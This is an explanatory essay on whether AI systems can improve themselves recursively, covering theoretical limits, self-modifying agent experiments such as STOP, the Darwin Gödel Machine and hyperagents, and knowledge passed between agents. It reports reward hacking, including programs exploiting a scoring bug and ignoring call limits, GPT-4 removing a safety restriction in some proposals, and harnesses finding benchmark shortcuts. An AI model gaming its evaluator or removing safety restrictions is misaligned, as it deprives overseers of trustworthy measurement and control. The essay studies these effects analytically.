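The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects this replacement. If the gate accepts it, the replacement is no better than the current program, and if the gate rejects it, the replacement is a real improvement. The replacement has to refer to its own code, but a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.

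The result also holds for gates that make random choices and are wrong up to a third of the time, and for programs that only have to find one improvement among many proposals. It holds for any score that measures what programs do, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues compare the replacement to an AI system that learns to exploit its evaluator.

The theorem assumes that the gate always reaches a decision and must handle every possible program. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes if it also rejects some good ones. The Gödel machine does this, assuming its axioms are true, by rejecting any change it can't prove is an improvement. An unsolvable general problem can still have easy cases. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* similarly notes that the lack of a method that works for all programs doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe.

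The theorem still applies to a gate that runs simulations, because such a gate is still a program that has to stop and decide. The theorem as stated doesn't cover a gate that uses physical measurements, because those come from outside the computation. But a replacement with access to the same measurements could defeat the gate in the same way.

In practice, developers test a limited number of changes for a limited time. A program can do this well by running every candidate and choosing one that scores higher on the test, but the test may not measure what the developers want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. How much this matters depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero had to beat its predecessor at Go, which is close to what its designers wanted it to be good at, whereas a short test of an AI researcher might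 miss most of what makes research valuable.

Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety applies to only one version of the code, so a program that keeps changing needs a new proof for each version, although he suspects that this is easier after a small change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) studies this problem formally. It treats self-modification as a function from each program to the next and examines whether a guarantee still holds after the change.

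### What can a program gain by modifying itself?

Even a perfect gate would be useless if there were no improvements to find. Yampolskiy's survey collects arguments that improvements must run out. Physics limits how fast any computer can run. Some games, such as checkers, have been solved, so nobody can improve on the best known play. Other problems can't be solved by any program. These limits could be far above human ability, and they apply to civilisations as well.

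He also sketches a proof that intentional recursive self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve a certain problem, but modifies itself and then solves it. The original program made the modification, so the modification was part of its solution, and it could solve the problem after all. This contradicts the assumption, so the program can't have made such a modification.

The argument depends on two meanings of "can't solve". It can mean that a program will never solve the problem, even by rewriting itself. Usually, though, we mean that the program can't solve it with its present methods in a reasonable time. If a program would need a million years to solve a problem, and spends a week rewriting itself so that it needs only an hour, it has become more capable.

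Matthew Mahoney, whose work Yampolskiy describes, considers a program that produces a better program, which produces a better one, and so on. He shows that the information in the nth program grows at most in proportion to log n. Anyone with the first program can recreate the nth by running the process n times, so they need only the first program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. After a million rounds, the process has added only about 20 bits.

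This limit assumes that nothing enters from outside. A program that reads data or runs experiments can gain far more information, so the limit no longer applies in the same form. Even for a closed program, the limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because information in this sense isn't the same as ability. The rules of Go and a learning algorithm fit into a fairly short description, and AlphaGo Zero needed little else except random numbers and a great deal of computing. That description in some sense implied the program's skill, but nobody could play like that until the program had done the computing.

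Lu (2026) proves a different limit in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. Suppose a program can consult a source of answers, A, such as a database, and can rewrite its solver, its evaluator and even its method of improvement as often as it likes. If A is enough to carry out every rewrite, and the whole process always stops with the right answer to a yes-or-no problem for every input, then a program that has access to A but never rewrites itself could also solve that problem, given unlimited time and memory.

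One fixed program can simulate any program that modifies itself without outside help, including any changes to the way it makes changes, so the self-modifying program can't decide anything that a fixed program couldn't. In particular, no amount of self-modification will enable it to solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

Lu stresses that this doesn't limit practical improvement. In one of his examples, an agent has a slow method for solving some problem and stores more and more of its answers in a table. The range of questions the agent can answer quickly can keep growing indefinitely, but the class of problems it could solve with unlimited time never changes.

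In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from Lu's work, that repeated internal revision won't produce the "qualitative capability jump" people associate with recursive self-improvement. This is right if the jump means solving problems that no program could have solved before, even with unlimited time. But Good's argument needs only machines that are much better than people at designing machines, and Lu's theorem doesn't rule them out.

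Lu's theorem applies to a program that learns from data, a teacher or experiments, as long as these count as part of what the program can consult. A fixed set of training data doesn't change the class of solvable problems, since a program could contain the data. Only an unlimited supply of answers that no program could compute would enlarge it. But we can infer very little from the theorem about how much a program can improve by running experiments. If human thought is computable, the theorem also applies to civilisation, and people still invented writing and computers.

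Lu also ran a small experiment in which programs learned a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. Some could revise how they chose questions. Lu then changed which inputs were common and measured the share of inputs whose answers were already certain, averaged over the learning process. In the larger version of the task, this share was about 50% for programs that revised their method and 9% for those that kept the old one. But a simple fixed method that chose the best question from the current sample reached 53%, and examined 768 samples per task instead of 49,920.

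### Does a program need to understand itself?

A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Yampolskiy suggests that self-improving software might have the same problem, and that it could get worse as the software became more complex. Zhang and colleagues propose that there is a threshold of self-understanding below which self-improvement can't last.

The mathematician John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. He designed a self-reproducing machine that contained a description of itself. It followed the description to build a new machine, then copied the description into the new machine.

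Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a program can keep improving itself without human help only if it can recover its own code, simulate how that code runs, evaluate the result, and change the code accordingly. They call this "introspection", by which they mean only a kind of computation that doesn't require consciousness.

One of several proven results about programs of this kind is that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. This means that no part of the code is permanently protected, including any safety rules written there. The proof uses a procedure that works through every possible text and accepts every change, so it doesn't show that the program would find improvements any faster than by trying everything.

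Another theorem, proved by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to the conjecture. If a finite program can make any chosen edit to any part of its code and remain able to do so, with no outside source for the code, it must contain a description of itself and something that can read and use the description.

These assumptions exclude a lot of ordinary software. A program can often read its own source code from a file, so it doesn't need to carry a separate description of itself. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition of autonomy, it would then depend on outside support, but it might still improve a great deal. It also needn't be able to change everything. A coding system could make many useful changes to itself while leaving its file reader alone. So the theorem doesn't establish that lasting improvement requires introspection.

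This theorem would still hold if the program received rewards from experiments, because a reward may show which version did better but doesn't give the program access to its own code. Zhang and colleagues also prove, much as Moser and colleagues do, that no program can recognise every improvement in advance. Outside tests can avoid this limit by selecting changes after they have been made, though the program then depends on the tests.

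They think current language models have not been shown to cross the threshold. One reason is that a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can process at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. This matters most if the unit being considered is a single model. If it also includes the training software and the computers that store the weights, the larger system may already have much of the missing access.

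Evolution is a problem for a stronger version of the conjecture, that nothing can keep improving without understanding itself. Natural selection produced human brains from much simpler ones, although no animal had to simulate its own brain or choose its mutations. Animals do pass on a description of themselves in their DNA, which is close to von Neumann's condition, but this isn't introspection as Zhang and colleagues define it. They put blind change below their threshold because the system doesn't work out the changes itself.

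Civilisation doesn't have a complete description of itself either. People improved their tools for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about how their brains worked, because they could try a new tool and see whether it helped. A program that can test its changes against the world might likewise improve without much self-understanding. The conjecture is more plausible for a program that has to judge its changes entirely by itself.

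## Have self-modifying AI systems kept improving?

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves and test the results, much as EURISKO did, but with a language model proposing the changes. Most of these programs change the model's scaffold, or harness, rather than its weights. The scaffold is the code around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools, stores its notes and determines when it stops. It is ordinary text, so a model that can write code can edit it.

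A program's score can rise without the program getting better at improving itself, as happened with AlphaGo Zero. The gains may also level off after a few rounds, or disappear when someone changes the task or the model.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for better versions, scores them and returns the best. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, while GPT-4 stayed the same throughout.

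This required a way of scoring improvers. For n tasks, the score of an improver I is

û(I) = (1/n) × [u₁(I(s₁)) + … + uₙ(I(sₙ))],

where sᵢ is a starting program for task i, I(sᵢ) is the improver's revised version, and uᵢ measures how well that version works. An improver scores well by making other programs better, so a higher score is fairly direct evidence of a better improver.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string has a label for whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of 1s, and some of the labels are wrong. A program has to predict the labels of new strings. Over five runs, average accuracy on new puzzles rose during one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use more elaborate search methods, such as keeping several promising solutions and developing each further.

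The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five other tasks without changing it. It beat the original on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem called 3SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations.

So GPT-4 produced a better improver, and some of the benefit transferred. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at improving other programs may be no better at improving itself. Three rounds of gains are also too few to establish a lasting trend. The process took many more calls to the model than using the finished improver, because scoring each candidate meant running it on the tasks.

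With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. One problem was that GPT-3.5 sometimes suggested changes, such as random text replacements, that did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code. The loop therefore needed a model good enough to make useful changes. Zelikman and colleagues don't consider the system full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed.

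### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate model reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement.
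3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The agents' code changes, while the model, the tests, the method of suggesting improvements and the rules for the archive stay fixed. The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. They also ran versions with one part missing:

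| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the full system's best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.

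In the most informative version, the starting agent makes every change, even after the system has produced better coding agents. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore didn't need recursion, though the other 11 points suggest that better agents also made better modifications.

Some more direct evidence of this is that the modified agents were less likely to produce a broken successor. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

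However, Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rounds but not the cost. They estimate that a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. A fairer comparison would spend another $12,000 on the fixed improver. That might not close the gap, since its gains had already begun to taper off, but it would show how much of the full run's advantage came from higher spending.

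The best SWE-bench agent transferred well to some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers also take these results as evidence that the agents' improvements generalise, but gains of about one point could easily be noise.

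Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's 14.2%, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. Some of the changes would be useful almost anywhere, such as a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file.

The archive made dead ends less of a problem than in a system that always builds on its best agent, because the search could return to older agents. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestry included two agents that scored worse than their parents. But nobody ran the experiment long enough to find out whether the improvements would stop, and Zhang and colleagues treat this as an open question.

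### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind also presented in 2025, is a coding agent for discovering algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program meant to solve a given problem, automatic tests score the results, and the search continues from promising versions. The search changes that program but not AlphaEvolve itself, so running it for longer may find a better algorithm without making AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one.

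Google's other work could still close the loop. Chen and colleagues note that systems like AlphaEvolve have discovered algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI. Suppose one such algorithm made the next model 1% cheaper to train, and a later version of AlphaEvolve used that model. AlphaEvolve would have contributed to its own improvement. But unless the new model found further savings, it would have done so only once, like the $10,000 bond in Yudkowsky's example.

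### Letting the improver change

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at modifying themselves. This is plausible for coding agents, but it wouldn't hold for an agent that learned to write better poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that makes modifications, and it can edit both. The language model and the tests are still fixed, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing parents was too.

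This brought no advantage on coding. After 80 rounds, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's. The hyperagents also learned two other tasks together over 100 rounds: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while it learns.

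On new papers, the hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71, but it stayed at 0 when the modifying part was fixed. On a new robot task, they reached 0.372, compared with 0.213 with that part fixed. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 0.59 on the papers and 0.348 on the robot task. Its differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant.

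The rise from 0 to 0.71 overstates how much the hyperagents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers weren't in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early progress came just from fixing this. The underlying model may already have been fairly good at the task.

They also measured the ability to improve separately from the task score. Their measure, "imp@50", works like this:

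1. Take the part of an agent that makes modifications, and prevent it from changing.
2. Give it a task agent and 50 rounds in which to produce better ones.
3. Subtract the first task agent's test score from that of the best new one.

The researchers applied this test to a task that the hyperagents hadn't trained on, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The original modifying part had a median gain of 0. Modifying parts that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots gained 0.63, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), while those from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing. In a further experiment, nearly all of the hyperagents' advantage came from the modifying part they brought with them rather than from their task skills. The hyperagents had developed general aids such as a lasting memory and a way of tracking their own performance.

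This is stronger evidence of recursion than the earlier systems provide, because the ability to improve increased and then helped with an unfamiliar task. But the starting agent had again scored 0 because of its output format. A modifying part that had already learned to fix formats could make a large gain from that fix alone, so 0.63 might overstate the general improvement. Repeating the test with a starting agent that already used the correct format would help distinguish general improvement from the effect of fixing the format.

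The evidence that improvement continues is much weaker. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that transfer followed by 200 further rounds reached 0.64, hardly more than the 0.63 after 50 rounds. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't establish that progress had stopped, but they give no sign of acceleration either. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

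It is also hard to choose which agents to build on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best agent now may not be the one that can produce the best descendants. For example, an agent might get a high score by adding dozens of special cases to its code, leaving code that its successors can't safely edit. To address this problem, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to measuring the ability to improve, but researchers have to wait for those descendants first.

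### How search alone can raise a score

Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of solving any given task, and that every attempt is independent. It also has tests that can tell whether an answer is correct. In each round of self-modification, it doubles the number of attempts it makes, then submits an answer that passes the tests if it has found one. With n attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

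| Rounds of self-modification | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 51% |
| 2 | 4 | 76% |
| 3 | 8 | 94% |

All of the gain in the last column comes from the agent trying more often. Each attempt still has a 30% chance of success, so the agent is no better at solving a task than before, even though a graph of the column would look like rapid self-improvement.

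A control run could reveal this by giving the original agent eight attempts per task and the same tests. The original would also solve 94%, so the modifications contributed nothing beyond the extra attempts. If it solved only 80% with the same computing budget, something else, such as a better tool, would have to explain the other 14 points.

One of the changes the Darwin Gödel Machine found was to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best answer. Comparing it with a fixed improver tests whether self-modification helped the search for better agents. But the fixed improver can also discover repeated attempts, so that comparison doesn't test how much of either system's gain came from the extra attempts. Running the starting agent with the same computing budget per task would test that.

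Searching through many agents can also raise the best score by luck. Suppose 80 agents each have a 40% chance of solving any given task, and a researcher tests each agent on 50 tasks. The luckiest will probably score around 57%, though none is better than the others. If the researcher tested that agent again on new tasks, it would score about 40%. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly guarded against this on SWE-bench by testing its most promising agents on 200 tasks.

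Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control that the example needs in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested three language models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one method, a model revised its harness over five rounds. In another, the model kept the original harness and attempted each task five times. Both methods had access to tests that could identify a correct answer.

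The original harness solved an average of 67.6% of tasks in one attempt, and the revised harness solved 69.7%. Retrying with the original harness worked better than revising it. The original solved 82.0% of tasks with five attempts, while the revision method solved 79.0%, even counting any correct answer found during its five rounds of revision.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a revised harness worked on new tasks. They revised the harness using 45 tasks, chose the best version using another ten, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The original and revised harnesses both averaged 63.2%.

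But extra attempts don't explain every gain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar video games whose players must work out the rules for themselves. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 take 2,000 actions in each of 25 games, either with a fixed harness or with one it could revise while playing. Its average score was 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with the revisable one. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2 respectively. The models wrote themselves useful tools, such as one for finding differences between successive images of the game.

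Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better harness to help, because a model can solve most of the solvable tasks with very simple tools. An unfamiliar game gives the model more to discover and more detailed feedback. So self-modification can help even when the amount of computing or number of actions is fixed. The experiment doesn't show whether revising the harness for one game made a model better at revising it for the next. Each harness was for a single game, so the result is better evidence of useful adaptation than of recursive self-improvement.

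### Why a fixed model limits the gains

A scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has. If the model can fix a bug but keeps losing track of which file it is in, a better editing tool may be enough. If the model can't understand the bug with any help a scaffold can provide, further changes to the scaffold won't help. As self-modification removes failures of the first kind, a larger share of the remaining failures will be of the second kind, and progress will slow.

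In experiments with the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-3.5 was too weak to make reliable improvements. The underlying model limits both how well the finished agent can perform and how well the system can search for a better one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also expect its underlying model to limit it.

Replacing the model can get past this limit. The best SWE-bench agent's score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% when it was given Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without any further self-modification. But that gain came from Anthropic's work on the new model, not from the agent's own loop. If continued progress depends on such replacements, the self-improving system is at most the larger one that includes Anthropic.

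Researchers have tried many ways of having a system train its own model instead. Typically, the model generates answers, a test or judge selects the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. This changes the weights but doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a model's programming scores rose over successive rounds of training and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the tests correctly identified working programs. So a reliable reward isn't enough for lasting progress if training becomes unstable.

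### Fixed benchmarks and faulty rewards

A self-modifying system can stop improving because it reaches the top score on a fixed benchmark. Once it solves every task, no further change can raise its score, so the loop has no way to select a better agent, even though a much better one might still be possible. The three-stage puzzle box limited the children in a similar way.

Benchmarks also contain patterns unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found an example in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for improving the harness, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result was possible, and that option was always right. Three different automatic improvement methods all found that an agent could choose it without doing the mathematics.

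Keeping some questions back for a final test didn't solve the problem, because those questions had the same flaw. One revised agent correctly answered all 53 final questions that had the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. Although the agent hadn't seen the final questions before, its score was still poor evidence of mathematical ability.

A more extreme case came from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. A program for a very small language model grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task used in the search. By then the program no longer used the language model. It instead followed fixed instructions for the kinds of task in the benchmark, including a list of where to look for 47 objects. The stronger model that wrote the program had apparently supplied much of this knowledge.

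Ding and colleagues divided the gain in each experiment into three parts. They estimated the effect of shortcuts by disabling the ones they had found and measuring how far the score fell. They estimated the effect of extra computing by giving the original harness as much computing as the improved one. The remainder was the most that could be due to a generally better harness. In 21 experiments with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% and extra computing for 14%, leaving at most about a third for general improvement.

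The average combines very different results across tasks. Shortcuts explained almost all of the gain on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench, more than half of each significant gain remained after accounting for both shortcuts and computing. Even there, a few of the revised harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks, so the remainder is only an upper limit on lasting improvement.

Faulty rewards are more dangerous to a self-improving system than to an ordinary program, because later changes build on whatever the reward selected. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, an error in the scoring code allowed a program to get an "accuracy" of more than 1,000% by returning its predictions in an unexpected form. Since even perfect predictions would score only 100%, the search would favour programs that exploited the error until somebody fixed the code.

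A similar problem arose with the limits on how many times a program could call the model. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce these limits, programs that ignored them performed better, and the improver selected those programs. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvers, GPT-4 removed a safety restriction in 0.42% of cases, usually with a comment about efficiency. Telling it not to remove the restriction did not reduce the rate. This behavior doesn't require any intention to deceive, because a search for higher scores tends to find changes that raise them, including ones the designers didn't want.

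### Bounded self-refinement and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and concluded that nearly all of them study bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better according to a fixed, external standard, such as a set of programming tests. They distinguish this from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes its standards or its method of improvement, and there is no fixed external standard to judge the result.

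The Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve are bounded in this sense, because their designers choose the tests in advance. Hyperagents fit the distinction less neatly because they can change their method of improvement, as the definition of open-ended improvement requires, but can't change the tests. So a system can be recursive, getting better at finding improvements, and still be bounded by a fixed definition of what counts as an improvement.

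Most of the reviewed papers were new (74% dated from 2026), and companies may not publish their most advanced work. The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers usually study than of what is possible.

Some recent systems let the standard used to judge their agents change. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its agents and their evaluators together. The tests can become harder as the agents improve, which could prevent the agents from reaching the top of a fixed benchmark. But changing the tests makes progress harder to measure. If an agent scores 60% on one test and its successor scores 70% on another, the successor may be better or its test may be easier. To compare them, researchers would need to give both agents the same computing budget and a separate set of tasks that neither the agents nor the evaluators could change.

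## Can software accumulate knowledge as a civilisation does?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already works a little like a culture, since later agents inherit code that earlier ones wrote. Levy thought machines could go much further and build up a culture of their own. If he's right, then even if only a civilisation can improve itself recursively, that civilisation could consist of programs.

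### What accumulation requires

Social learning alone is not enough to accumulate knowledge, since many species learn from one another without accumulating much, as *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) points out. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes an artificial society of language-model agents, takes three further conditions from research on human culture: learners have to copy accurately, keep the changes that help, and then refine or combine them. The group also needs some members who try new things, a store of knowledge that outlasts its members, and enough contributors, because each discovers little.

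A small difference in copying can have a large effect. Suppose that each generation retains a share r of what the last one knew and discovers a further amount a. Its knowledge K then follows

K(n + 1) = rK(n) + a,

and if r is less than 1, K levels off at a/(1 − r). A society that retains 90% levels off at ten generations' worth of discoveries, while one that retains 99% reaches a hundred. Perfect copying removes the ceiling, but knowledge still grows only in a straight line unless knowing more also helps each generation to discover more.

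Software has an advantage over people because copying a trained model copies everything it has learned. But two models trained separately usually can't exchange weights, even if they have the same design, because the weight in a given position may play a different role in each. Knowledge has to pass between them as text, code or examples, much as it does between people.

Software can store information easily, and automatic tests can select for some kinds of success. Variation is harder to get, because copies of one model have had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n copies each estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent estimates, which is about five for either a thousand or ten thousand copies. Searching for inventions isn't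 the same as averaging estimates, and different instructions or experiences can make copies less alike, but running more copies still won't necessarily produce proportionally more ideas.

### Content and architecture

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, meaning its knowledge, skills and procedures. He thought major improvements in architecture, the basic design by which a mind learns and thinks, were rare. If some people were given slightly better brains but left isolated in a forest, he thought, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has accumulated so much more content.

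Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion by comparing humans with other animals. Many animals had followed their own ways of life for millions of years longer than humans, but he argued that humans had the architecture to develop content that let them outcompete those animals. He guessed that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, would take AI from below the human level to above it.

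They also disagreed about whether AIs would share what they learned. If knowledge spreads easily, a whole economy can grow together, but if it doesn't, one AI can get far ahead. Hanson thought that shared standards and leaked information keep competitors close together. He believed this was the main reason farming and industry produced less unequal results than some earlier innovations, such as the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated all others.

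Yudkowsky expected AIs to have such different designs that they could hardly trade knowledge. Even two AIs with the same design might form their concepts independently, in which case their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in most technologies, and thought this would make sharing easier.

Later commentators have checked these predictions against language models and do not fully agree on how well they held up. Hanson's predictions about sharing have been more accurate. Nearly all leading models use one basic architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. But developers still train most new models without reusing the weights of old ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

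The dispute over the importance of content is harder to judge. The most general AI systems have learned from a large part of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view. But Hanson also thought Lenat's Cyc project was a promising way to supply content. Yudkowsky considered it hopeless and was right, and a fairly simple architecture turned out to be able to absorb human content by itself. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the importance of architecture. Hanson replies that this is very weak evidence against him, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content.

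Yudkowsky did worse on computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a human's, whereas progress since then has depended on enormous increases in computing power. His guess could still be right, because nobody knows how efficient the best possible design would be, but anyone who relied on it would have been very surprised by the 2010s.

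Language models show that software can absorb a civilisation's content. Researchers have begun to test directly whether a population of programs can also keep adding to it.

### Passing knowledge down a chain

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied whether knowledge can accumulate across generations of small neural networks that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent had to predict the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to visit goals on a small grid in a hidden order. Agents in each new generation could watch the best agent from the previous one, but less and less often, until they acted alone. They received no reward for imitating it.

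The researchers compared these generations with a single agent that had as much experience as all of them combined. The generations did better on both tasks, and also on a version of the travelling-salesperson problem, in which an agent must find a short route through a set of cities, some in unknown places.

Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck in behaviour it learned early, and Cook and colleagues found that resetting part of a single network during training also improved it. Combining resetting with inheritance worked better than either alone.

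Agents that had trained with a very accurate teacher accumulated less knowledge on the sequence task, apparently because they depended on the teacher and explored too little. The researchers chose the best member of each generation for the next to watch, so this part of the selection came from outside the system. When each generation trained new weights on the travelling-salesperson problem, progress slowed after the second generation.

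Agents can also pass on advice in words. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a video game for two lives and then wrote advice for its successor, over ten generations. Across ten games, scores rose in every game that the first generation hadn't already mastered. There were occasional setbacks in two of these, partly because a single wrong move could make one game unwinnable.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much information such messages lose, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player has to set two dials to match the brightness of two lamps, then press two buttons in the right order with another move in between. Either one agent played eight lives and remembered everything, or eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The worlds' designers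 could fit all the rules into a note of this length, and every model did very well when given that note.

All six language models in the study learned more slowly in a chain than as a single agent. The eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life for four of the models, and on its third life for the other two. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from experience.

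To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could read. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| How the knowledge passes on | Average score out of 5, lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| Each note draws on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note draws on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Each new agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
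| One agent plays every life and remembers them | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full record did as well as one that had gone through all the recorded events itself. People can't do this, since reading a master carpenter's diary doesn't give the reader the carpenter's skill. When agents passed on notes instead, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. If it takes three successive agents to work out a rule, the first has only an unexplained observation. With no sign that it matters, the agent leaves it out of the note, so the next agent can't combine it with its own observations.

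The chains preserved earlier findings well. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes retained 89% of correct facts from one generation to the next, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Asking the writers to record evidence or revise the old note helped little, but longer notes helped, presumably because they had room for observations that nobody yet understood.

The record of eight lives in these worlds fits into a model's working memory, but a civilisation's whole record would not, so someone has to summarise it. Human societies limit what is lost by keeping original sources as well as textbooks. Software could easily do the same, though each agent would still have to find the relevant part. Liu's worlds, like the three-stage puzzle box, have a fixed solution, so the chains show how quickly agents approach a limit rather than whether they could keep improving without one.

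### Learning from peers

Unlike a chain, which has one contributor at a time, a civilisation has many who can compare results. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents that worked on their own tasks but could copy from one another. It defines "recursive social improvement" by two conditions: one agent must revise a procedure that another then copies and revises again, and the group must outperform the same number of independent learners using the same total resources. Without the second condition, any group that used few resources to share its results might qualify.

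The agents worked in groups of five and wrote "skill files", instructions for answering requests with several precise requirements. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, test one, copy one from a peer, or leave its collection unchanged. The researchers measured resource use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The groups met the first condition, since knowledge passed from agent to agent. By the end, 83% of the skills in use in groups based on GPT-OSS-120B, and 57% in groups based on GLM-5.3-Flash, had been revised, copied and revised again. The groups did not clearly meet the second condition. At equal cost, they scored only 0.14 and 0.98 percentage points higher than independent learners, and neither difference was statistically significant.

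Copying also reduced variety. All five skills in a GPT-OSS group typically came from a single early revision, compared with almost five separate revisions when the agents worked alone. The skills in a GLM group came from an average of 2.3 early revisions.

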